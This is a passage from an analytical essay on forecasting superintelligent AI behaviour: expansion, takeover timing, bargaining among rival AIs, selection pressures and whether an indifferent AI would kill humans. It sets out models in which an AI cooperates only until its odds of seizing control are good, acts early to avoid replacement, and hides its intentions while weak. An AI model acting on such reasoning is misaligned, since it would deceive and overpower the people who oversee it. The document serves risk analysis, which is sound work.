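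A system that uses a lot of energy is harder to hide because it has to get rid of the heat. A complete Dyson sphere at Mercury's distance from a star like the Sun would have a temperature of about 630 K if it radiated only outwards. It would block the star's visible light and glow in the infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues searched for this pattern in *Project Hephaistos* (2024) by combining data from the Gaia satellite with two infrared surveys, 2MASS and WISE. In a July 2026 *Project Hephaistos* follow-up, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two candidates.

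A Dyson sphere candidate is far from a confirmed discovery, because warm dust around a star, or a dusty galaxy behind it, can also produce extra infrared light. Even a confirmed Dyson sphere would be ambiguous evidence about expansion, because it would show that someone had captured a star's energy but had apparently left most of the neighbouring stars alone.

### From what is possible to what an agent would choose

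Armstrong and Sandberg give several reasons to expect a civilisation to expand. Some groups would want to settle other galaxies or escape their rulers, and the rulers might send probes first to stop them. A civilisation might also spread out to survive disasters or to keep others from taking the same resources. The reasons involving rebellious groups apply to a civilisation with many factions and much less to a single superintelligence whose copies all share its goals, though it might still worry about rivals elsewhere.

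Even an agent that always wanted more resources might not expand beyond the Sun if it were impatient. With a discount rate of 5% a year, energy that it obtains in 44 years counts for about 12% of its full value, so building a Dyson swarm could be worthwhile. A galaxy that its probes reach in a million years counts for essentially nothing. A patient agent with the same goal would launch the probes, since it could reach millions of galaxies using only a few hours of the Sun's output.

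The pi-computing system could use every planet and star it can reach, because distant machines can work on different stretches of digits without waiting for one another. The system that wants a high score needs very little energy to display it, so the amount it takes would depend on how much protection it wants. The instruction-following system might build as much industry as either of the others if its users kept asking for more, but it might also never leave Earth.

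## Working out when it would act, and how it would deal with rival AI systems

A superintelligence would start out on computers that other people own and can switch off. It may later behave completely differently, even if its goals never change. While others can stop it, cooperating keeps it running and may bring it money, computers and trust. Once nobody can stop it, it may have little reason to trade for what it could take. Similarly, a small country that wants its neighbour's grain buys it, while an empire might send an army. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise finds power-seeking easier to predict in agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

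### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a system is considering an attempt to take control of the resources it wants. It values success at 1 and failure at 0. Its chance of success is p₁ if it tries now and p₂ if it tries later, and *r* is the chance that someone replaces it in the meantime, which it also values at 0. Waiting is better if

(1 − r) × p₂ > p₁

Suppose the system has a p₁ = 0.3 chance of success if it acts now, and a p₂ = 0.8 chance if it waits and isn't replaced first. If the chance of replacement is 50%, waiting gives it a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of success, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 70%, waiting gives it a 0.24 chance, so it acts now, even though it will probably fail. The two choices are equally good when the chance of replacement is 62.5%.

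A system that expects to be replaced soon may therefore act even when its odds of success are poor. But this depends on what would replace it. If the successor would achieve an outcome worth 0.2 by the system's own standards, waiting with a 70% risk of replacement is worth 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so the system waits.

The same reasoning applies if the system can reconsider every year. If its annual risk of being replaced is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if its chance of success will grow by more than a quarter in that time. Since no probability can exceed 1, it will act at the latest once its chance of success passes 80%. With an annual risk of 1%, it might wait until its chance is 99%. A secure system can wait longer for good odds, so if it ever does act, it will probably succeed.

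The system could also cooperate for good. If lasting cooperation is worth *c* to it, it compares three numbers:

p₁, (1 − r) × p₂ and c

Suppose *c* is 0.5. At a 50% risk of replacement, acting is worth 0.3, waiting 0.4 and cooperation 0.5, so the system would choose cooperation. At a 10% risk, waiting is worth 0.72, more than cooperation, so the system would cooperate only until its chance to act came.

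The system may have no way to commit itself to cooperating, however. If it cooperates today and later finds that its chance of successfully taking control has risen to 0.8, it will do better to stop cooperating and try. Cooperation lasts only if the system can't go back on it, or if it remains worth more than an attempt to take control, as it may for a system that already gets nearly everything it wants.

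### Why good behaviour by a weak system is ambiguous

A weak system may cooperate because it cares about the people it works with or because it is waiting. As with right answers to moral questions, good behaviour is informative only if a waiting system might have behaved differently. A forecaster might think both explanations equally likely, and believe there was an even chance that a waiting system would already have acted, perhaps because it expected to be replaced soon. Good behaviour would then lower her probability that the system is waiting from 1/2 to 1/3. How much she learns depends on what the system believed about its position.

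In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) compares the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which had low emissions during tests but polluted freely on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that predatory tendencies have survived thousands of generations of punishment because people who have them usually restrain themselves when they might get caught.

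Hendrycks describes another possibility that involves no concealment. A system might start with only slight selfish tendencies and no wish to control anyone. As it gains power, it finds that selfish behaviour helps with its other goals, and the tendency grows. Asking this system about its plans during testing wouldn't have helped, because it had none at that point.

### One dominant system or many

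Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses the possibility that one project would gain a decisive advantage over all others combined. That project's chance of success in the timing calculation would then be close to 1.

Whether a lead becomes decisive depends partly on how fast abilities grow. If two projects follow the same path, one is a time *L* ahead, and abilities double in every period *d*, the leader is ahead by a factor of

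2^(L/d)

A six-month lead gives a factor of about 1.4 if abilities double every year, but 64 if they double every month.

Hendrycks considers a single dominant AI unlikely. He thinks the idea assumes that ability would jump almost overnight, before other AI agents had time to spread. He expects many systems to improve gradually instead. Individuals, companies and armies want different things from their AIs, several systems can work in parallel, and a varied group usually makes better decisions than any of its members. Weaker firms also copy stronger designs, which reduces the leader's advantage.

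These are good reasons to expect many systems, but weaker reasons to expect them to be equally strong. Google dominates web search although other search engines exist. But a decisive advantage requires more than beating the nearest rival. A system 64 times as strong as each of its rivals would still be weaker than 100 of them acting together, if their strengths simply add up. It would have a decisive advantage only if they couldn't form an alliance in time.

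A dominant system might not behave like one agent. If it delegates work to other systems, they may have goals of their own. Hendrycks gives the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which urged Americans to eat more cheese in 2010 while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Giving every part the same goal wouldn't fully solve this, because the parts can together produce a result that none of them wants. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if every resident wants some diversity.

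### Why rivals might prefer a bargain

If no system dominates, each has to decide whether to fight its rivals or make a deal. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing on the likely result in advance. Its model of states can also describe any two parties that can either divide something or fight over it.

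Let the stronger side's chance of winning be *p*, and let the winner take everything, which is worth 1. War costs the stronger side c_A and the weaker side c_B. The stronger side expects p − c_A from a war and the weaker side 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger side a share *x* with

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes by fighting, the stronger side expects 50% from war and the weaker side 30%. Any split that gives the stronger side between 50% and 70% would leave both better off than war.

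Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. If both are risk-averse, the range of deals that both prefer to war is wider. For example, if each side's utility is the square root of its share, and war lowers each side's utility by 0.1, the stronger side would accept as little as 25% rather than fight, and the weaker as little as 9%. Two satiable systems should therefore find it easier to agree than two systems that always want more.

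A system with an all-or-nothing goal is a harder case. If the stronger side needs 80% of the resources to achieve anything, a 60% share is worthless to it, and it would rather fight. But a lottery with a 60% chance of winning everything would give it the same odds as a war, without the losses from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that some peaceful bargains are better than war even when the stakes can't be divided.

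### When bargaining fails

Two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose one thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 70% chance. If each expects its losses from fighting to equal 10% of what is in dispute, they will demand at least 50% and 60% of it, which adds up to more than there is to share.

They could try to correct the mistake by exchanging information, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. According to Fearon, the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be strong, and explaining the plan could have ruined it.

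A side may also accept some risk of war to get better terms. Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, and thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival's losses from fighting would equal 30% of the stakes and a 40% chance that they would equal 10%. The rival will accept a demand for 70% of the stakes in either case, but will accept a demand for 90% only if its losses would be high. If war is worth 0.5 to the stronger side after its own losses, demanding 90% is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, compared with 0.7 for demanding 70%. The stronger side therefore does better by demanding 90%, even though this brings a 40% chance of war. Asking the rival about its losses wouldn't help, because it would claim that they would be low either way.

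Bargaining can fail even if both sides know everything, because they may be unable to make promises that the other can trust. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Each would like best of all to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust the other's promise. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from p_s to p_f, no peaceful split is safe when

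p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Suppose the stronger side wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% of the time if its rival does, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the total resources by fighting. The stronger side will attack unless peace gives it at least 65% of the resources, and its rival will attack unless peace gives it at least 45%. These shares add up to 110%, so no peaceful split can satisfy both sides.

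Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has, by itself, caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. An AI system might gain more from surprise if it could disable a rival's computers within minutes, though we have no record of such conflicts to judge by.

Changes in power are a more serious obstacle. A rising system might have a 30% chance of defeating an established rival this year and an 80% chance from next year onwards. War would do each side damage worth 10% of everything at stake. Each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, so the present year makes up 10% of the total value.

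Next year the rising system will be able to demand 90%, because its rival could expect only 10% from fighting. The best it can offer is to let its rival have everything this year, which makes peace worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 to the rival. A war now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the rival attacks. Both would prefer a permanent split that gave the rival 70%, but the rising system can't promise not to ask for more once it is stronger. In general, the established side will attack if

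δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)

where δ is the weight of each year relative to the one before, *c* is the established side's cost of war as a share of everything at stake, and p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances now and later. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later more than any future attack. Powell also attributes many breakdowns in bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power.

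This changes the timing calculation, because a system that waits for better odds gives others a reason to stop it before its odds improve. A higher p₂ may therefore bring a higher *r*. The system could reduce this danger by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their neighbours make compensating gains.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Rival AI systems might find it hard to concede data centres for the same reason, since whichever system gained them could then think faster.

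### Verifiable commitments and merged goals

AI systems might be able to solve some of these problems in ways that states can't. If the rising system verifiably made keeping its bargains a final goal, as Bostrom suggested agents might, it would stick to the 70% split next year. Two systems might also agree to be inspected by a program they both trust, which would report the odds of each winning a war and delete everything else it learned. Japan had no comparable way to prove its strength while keeping its plans secret.

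They could go further and build a single successor to pursue both their goals. Suppose one wants digits of pi, the other wants digits of *e*, and each unit of resources produces the same number of either. An obvious plan is to give the successor a weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But each unit of resources would then add 0.6 if the successor spent it on pi and 0.4 if it spent it on *e*, so it would spend everything on pi. The two systems could instead give it the utility function

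U = U_A^0.6 × U_B^0.4

where U_A is the number of digits of pi and U_B the number of digits of *e*. The successor does best by this measure if it spends 60% of its resources on pi and 40% on *e*. Both original systems get more than they would expect from a war, and neither has to spend anything on defending itself against the other.

Any agreement between rival AI systems depends on each being able to verify the other's goals. Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's goals. A superintelligence might be better at inspecting other systems, but its rival might also be better at misleading inspectors. An inspector would also have to know that no unaltered copy of the rival remained. Even an honest merger takes time, and a system that grows stronger before the merger is complete may want to renegotiate.

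Superintelligences would have strong reasons to look for a way to agree, though they might not always find one. If two of them merged successfully, a forecaster would have to treat them as one agent, which might have a decisive advantage that neither had alone. People might have no way to join such an agreement.

### Predicting what will spread

If many systems keep competing, a forecaster may be able to predict which kinds will become common without knowing their goals. Systems that spread faster will eventually make up most of the population, regardless of why they spread.

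In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied this reasoning to space settlement. In his model, colonists send out seeds that land at stars, grow there and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an unoccupied star, so the first to arrive gets it. After enough time, the colonists at the front must be those with the highest sustainable average speed, because all others have fallen behind.

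The model predicts that, on average, only one of all the seeds launched from each star at the front survives to settle another. Tough seeds are therefore very valuable. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, making them twice as tough has the same effect as halving the distance. If it takes a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive, it takes only a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

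But selection needs many generations to have a large effect. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, while probes that travel directly to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations. If one kind of colonist leaves 5% more descendants per generation than another, the ratio of the first kind to the second grows by a factor of more than 10²¹ in 1,000 generations, but only by about 16% in three.

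We can also infer less from selection about what the winners will eventually do with their resources. A patient system whose goal is to compute digits of pi can put all its resources into expansion first and compute later, so it may spread as fast as a system whose only goal is to spread. A system that starts computing immediately will fall behind. Over a long competition, selection would therefore remove impatient systems more reliably than it would remove any particular final goal.

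### Selection among AI systems on Earth

Hendrycks argues that AI development already meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. He expects the most influential systems to be selfish, in the sense that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

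An agent whose rule is to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will generally perform better. Competition may lead people to choose such agents despite the danger. Hendrycks imagines commanders who think that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% chance of disaster, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy does it.

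The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how selection changes a population. If copies inherit a trait exactly, its average value *z* changes in each generation by

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *w* is the number of copies each system leaves, w̄ is the average of *w*, and Cov(w, z) measures how strongly leaving more copies goes with having more of the trait. Suppose half of all agents have the weaker rule about breaking the law, and they leave 1.1 copies each while the others leave one. The covariance is 0.025 and the average is 1.05, so the share with the weaker rule rises by 0.025/1.05, from 50% to about 52.4%. After 50 generations it is above 99%.

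The equation also shows that the argument needs variation among systems. If every system is an exact copy of the same model, the covariance is zero and nothing changes. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where most of the variation would come from or whether it would consist of small or large changes. They add that firms borrow ideas from one another, so AI systems don't form separate family lines as animals mostly do, and that engineers can redesign a system in one large step. These points weaken the comparison with biological evolution. Hendrycks would reply that users adapt their systems to very different tasks and that selection requires only some resemblance between versions.

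The covariance can also be negative. If customers preferred agents that never break the law, and so copied them more often, the weaker rule would die out. Boudry and Friederich compare this to animal domestication, where breeders may select for docility. They argue that even ruthless competition between firms need not produce aggressive products.

This objection is strong when buyers can see the trait they want. Breeders can reject a dog that bites, but a harmful tendency can survive if those who have it know when to restrain themselves, as with Boehm's predatory people. The objection also assumes that people will keep deciding which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

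*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes a similar distinction by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They think evolving AI might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. The article argues that we are further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

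Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop selection altogether, and Hanson (2008) says that how our descendants behave in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. A single dominant system could also forbid others to compete, and merged systems would have no reason to race one another. A forecaster who expects any of these outcomes should go back to asking what the systems in control want, while one who expects lasting competition can learn more by asking what gets copied.

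Of the three candidates, the pi-computing system would probably wait while it was weak and take control once its odds of success were good. It could instead share resources with a rival, since any amount is useful to it. The system that wants a high score might settle for a small, secure share, but a threat to replace it could make it act early. The instruction-following system might be drawn into its users' conflicts, and competition could weaken its limits if customers prefer systems that refuse less.

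## Working out how it would treat humans

A superintelligence would also have to deal with humans. They own the computers, land and power stations at the start, but may end up as much the weaker side. A forecaster has to keep three outcomes apart:

- Humans lose control. AI systems hold effectively all the power, so people no longer decide what happens to humanity, although they might live comfortably.
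- Many people die, perhaps billions, but others survive.
- Everyone dies.

Some forecasts combine loss of control and deaths into one outcome, though people could lose control without anyone dying, and a failed takeover could kill many. Cappelen and colleagues, in a paper Svarc discusses in *Defending Alignment*, count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct or loses the ability to control its own destiny.

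Predicting whether a superintelligence would kill people requires a definition of death. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counts people as dead if a system rewires them into very different people without their consent, but not if they willingly continue as computer emulations of their brains.

### Threats, materials and bystanders

A system that is indifferent to what happens to people could still harm them because they threaten it, because it can use what they are made of, or because they live where it wants to build.

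A humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that killing people would probably be easier than making everything robust against whatever they built next. Several superintelligences that had agreed to share the available resources would have the same worry. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* notes that they wouldn't want to divide the resources again with a newcomer.

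This is a good reason to stop people from building AI, but doing so doesn't always require killing them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources on security and keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. A weaker system might need a larger share of its resources to guard against people. Greenblatt therefore expects more deaths if the systems that take over are only just strong enough to do so, although such systems might also spare people to keep their human allies.

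People and other living things are also a source of energy. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules. Burning it all would therefore provide a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight on the same land. Christiano calls this a rounding error, but even a small net gain would be reason enough for an indifferent system to burn it.

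Industrial growth is probably a bigger danger than either of these. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat alone could make Earth hard to live on within about a decade, and a Dyson swarm could later block Earth's sunlight. This could kill humans without anyone intending it. Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems had effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, most likely from this kind of growth.

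### A model of an indifferent agent

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) work out when an agent would leave a place alone if it didn't care what happened there. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent chooses an action in each region at every step. An action can both use up and produce resources, such as energy or machines. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility.

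Suppose the agent has a plan for the human region that would eventually produce more resources than it used, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it takes to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the human region. The proof is that an agent indifferent to what happens in that region gains nothing there by leaving it alone, and achieves less elsewhere.

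Slight concern for the region doesn't necessarily change this. The agent still takes resources from it if

V₁ − V₀ > Δu

where V₁ is the utility it can get elsewhere with the region's resources, V₀ is the most it can get elsewhere without them, and Δu is the largest difference that the region's own state can make to its utility. If V₁ is 1,003 and V₀ is 1,000, an agent with a Δu of 2 will take resources from the region. If Δu is 5, the theorem doesn't settle the matter.

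The theorem alone doesn't show that people would die, because "taking resources" could mean something as harmless as collecting sunlight in an empty desert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a harsher result from an example they call the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of cells, each containing 0, 1 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

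Suppose humans live in a region that reads 0110 and want it to stay that way, while the agent cares only about getting 1s in another region, which reads 0000. If it left the humans alone, it would have to burn two of its own cells to change the other two to 1s. If it burns all four human cells instead, it can change all four of its own to 1s, and the human region then reads XXXX.

The humans do little better if the agent values 1s in both regions equally. It will keep the two 1s in the human region but burn the 0s or turn them into 1s. Either way, the humans lose the 0110 they wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful maximiser is dangerous to people whether it ignores their region or cares about it in its own way.

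In the model, the agent leaves a region alone if extracting its resources would use up more than it gains, if the agent has no use for them, or if it cares enough about keeping the region as it is. Richer resources elsewhere wouldn't protect the region, because the agent can take those as well. It might postpone the extraction if all its machines were more useful elsewhere, but machines that can build more machines would remove that shortage.

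Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge their model's limits. It assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy and exists apart from the world it acts on, and it handles other powerful agents only crudely. Still, the model shows that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave humans alone needs to explain why Earth would not be worth using.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

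One possible explanation is that Earth is too small to matter. The share of the Sun's output that reaches a planet of radius *r* at a distance *d* is

πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)²

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. A system with a Dyson swarm could leave a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth and still capture nearly all of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, that a superintelligence would not have a reason to spare Earth just because doing so would use few of its resources. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same share of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. He could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he has some reason to, and his wealth makes almost no difference to whether he has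 one.

We can express the point with two numbers. Let *k* be the largest share of its resources that a system would give up to keep people alive, and let *c* be the share it would actually have to give up. The system will spare people if

k > c

If *k* is one in a million and *c* is one in 2.2 billion, the system can spare Earth's sunlight and would have been willing to give up about 2,200 times as much. If *k* is zero, it won't spare people however small *c* is. The size of the solar system affects only *c*.

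Apart from the sunlight it requires, protecting people might also slow the system's industry down. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and thinks it would very likely be less than a year. Suppose the expansion of the universe puts one ten-billionth of all reachable resources out of reach each year. A patient system would then lose about one part in 120 billion from a month's delay. An impatient system that discounts the future by 5% a year would lose about 0.4% of the value of everything it got after the delay, which is hundreds of millions of times as much. But an impatient system also has less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

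Competition could also make delays matter more. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to AI systems as a group, but a single system that fell a few days behind its rivals might lose much of its share. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

A system could also protect people without protecting Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system with a very small *k* might therefore keep people in shelters while it destroyed everything outside. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as computer emulations might take about a trillionth of its resources.

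People are safe only if every AI powerful enough to use Earth's resources has some reason not to, so a forecaster can't rely on one undemanding system. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would consider this a failure and build another AI.

### Whether people could pay their way

People might give a system such a reason by trading with it. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

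For example, suppose a system can make 100 circuit boards or 100 translations an hour, while a person can make one board or five translations. The system gives up one board for every translation it makes, but the person gives up only a fifth of a board. If the person makes five translations and trades them to the system for three boards, she ends up with three boards instead of one. The system gives up three boards for the translations instead of the five it would have given up by making them itself.

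This arithmetic takes it for granted that the person will continue to exist and keep her land, food and electricity. Suppose the system could use the same land and electricity to make 20 more boards an hour. Her work is worth at most five boards to it, even if she does it for nothing, so the system would gain more by taking her resources. Trade protects her only if

v > m

where *v* is the value of her work to the system and *m* is the value of what it could produce with the resources that keep her alive.

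Working horses could still pull ploughs and carts after people invented tractors and lorries, but their work was often no longer worth the feed, land and care they needed. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Soares points out that many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them around.

Unlike horses, humans own property and can make agreements, so they could live on rents and profits even if nobody needed their labour. Someone who owned a tiny part of a vastly larger economy might be rich. But this works only if the system respects her ownership even when it would profit more by taking the property.

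The model of regions leads to the same conclusion. An agent trades as long as trading gains it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it's reasonable to assume that trading gains more only if the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable system could take a person apart and use the atoms to make a better trading partner.

A superintelligence might also value people because it could learn from them later. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that a system that expects to learn a great deal should keep its options open, because humans and their environment would be hard to recreate. This is another case of the value of information, and it could justify using a small amount of resources to preserve people. It might not justify keeping eight billion of them, though, since storing detailed records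 and keeping a few people alive would take far fewer resources.

### Contracts between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein ask how the law could make trade more attractive than force. They argue that humans and AI systems with different goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace.

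Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. By attacking, a side that expects peace can get 4 instead of 3, and one that expects an attack can get 1 instead of 0, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little by itself. Economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small, profitable deals, and each side would then have something to lose by attacking.

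We can see how this works by repeating the game every year. Let δ be the weight each side gives to next year relative to this one. If an attack brings 4 once and is followed by permanent conflict worth 1 a year, peace is better when

3/(1 − δ) > 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

This is true whenever δ is more than 1/3, so even quite impatient sides would keep the peace. But the calculation assumes that the victim survives and can fight back. If one successful attack brought the system 4 every year forever, attacking would always be better than peace, which brings 3. Economic rights could therefore help with systems roughly as powerful as people, but they offer much less protection from a superintelligence with a decisive advantage.

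Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes the bargaining theory that Fearon used to explain wars between states and applies it to roughly human-level AI. The theory identifies two main obstacles to peace, and Goldstein thinks both would be especially serious between humans and AI. Each side might misjudge the other's strength, because people find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or understand its reasoning. And if AI abilities grew in sudden jumps, neither side could trust a promise that the other might soon be strong enough to break.

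He adds that humans often limit wars by recognising the same boundaries, such as a river or a ban on a type of weapon, but AI systems might not find these boundaries natural. He suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, designing AI systems to be more like humans, and giving them a place in democratic institutions.

The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar proposal in an interview with Wiblin. He wants developers to train AI systems to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and create institutions through which humans can make credible contracts with them. Risk aversion makes the rest easier, because a risk-averse system will accept a modest, certain payment instead of a risky attempt to take everything. But people would have to make these arrangements while they still had enough power for the system to need their agreement.

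### A little kindness

Even if people eventually had nothing to offer, they might survive because the system cared about them slightly. Christiano considers this the crux of the dispute. A powerful system would gain so little from killing people that even tiny preferences about them should matter more than the resources it would gain.

He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, helping aliens or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. Minds seem to acquire preferences in a messy way, and a new mind would have many opportunities to develop some concern for the civilisation that created it. Humans are also the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and they care at least a little about weaker creatures.

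A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives a numerical example of how a slight concern for people might affect a system's choices. Suppose the system loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much utility as it would gain from eight million stars. It would not kill everyone just to get the Sun, but it would if that were the only way to get billions of stars. If it could spare people by delaying its expansion a little and still get nearly all of those stars, it would delay. It might still give people only what they needed to stay alive.

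Soares answers that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is nearly as hard as giving it entirely good values. He accepts that an AI might well care a bit about something like humans, but it might still replace them with something it liked better. People who set out to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to suit their tastes, perhaps by removing the suffering of wild animals.

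Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to their book. A system that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it may have many reasons for acting that way.

Christiano replies that if people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the result, most people would try something else. He thinks avoiding an outcome as bad as murder doesn't require understanding perfectly what someone wants. His argument seems right if the system cares about what people want, but it doesn't help if the system only likes having certain human-shaped things around.

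A very small motive also has practical weaknesses. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small goals that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. A system might never get round to saving people, though one managing the industry of a whole solar system might be better placed to do so. A small motive would also protect people mainly after the system had taken over, because it wouldn't stop the system from killing them if that greatly improved its chance of taking over.

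### Simulators and other civilisations

A system that doesn't care about people might still spare them because it is wary of more powerful beings. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings, if any, whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might include distant civilisations, older superintelligences or the makers of a simulation we live in. He argues that they may have norms a new superintelligence would be wise to follow.

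One version of the idea involves a deliberate test. Christiano suggests that people elsewhere could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and then reward those that behave kindly. A real system might not be able to tell whether it was in such a test. Suppose it gives a small probability *s* to being in one, and believes that kindness would earn it a reward worth a share *g* of everything it could otherwise have. If sparing humans costs a share *c*, it should spare them when

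s × g > c

If *c* is one in a billion and *g* is one in a thousand, this is true once *s* is more than one in a million.

Greenblatt also considers trade with aliens the system might meet, and "acausal" trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something for the other because they expect the other to reason the same way. He says the trade would still work if only a tiny fraction of civilisations offered the system something in exchange for saving humans, even if all the others had better uses for their resources.

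All this depends on what the other parties want, and we have no evidence about that. A simulator could just as well reward a system for expanding quickly, and the same formula would then count against humans. The norms of a cosmic host might not favour humanity either. Bostrom himself warns that it may be unwise and selfish to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes adds that aliens would need a very specific kind of kindness, one that regrets the loss of existing humans so much that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for it.

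A system might also care only about the real world and ignore rewards in simulations. Even a successful trade might not save people as they are now, because an alien buyer could be satisfied with stored scans of their brains. These arguments somewhat weaken confident predictions of extinction, but they don't give people anything to rely on.

### Estimates of how many would survive

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He considers three main causes of death.

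| Cause | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them against their will | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%. Greenblatt estimates that if humanity isn't wiped out, about 35% of people die on average. With the 24% rounded to 25%, the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

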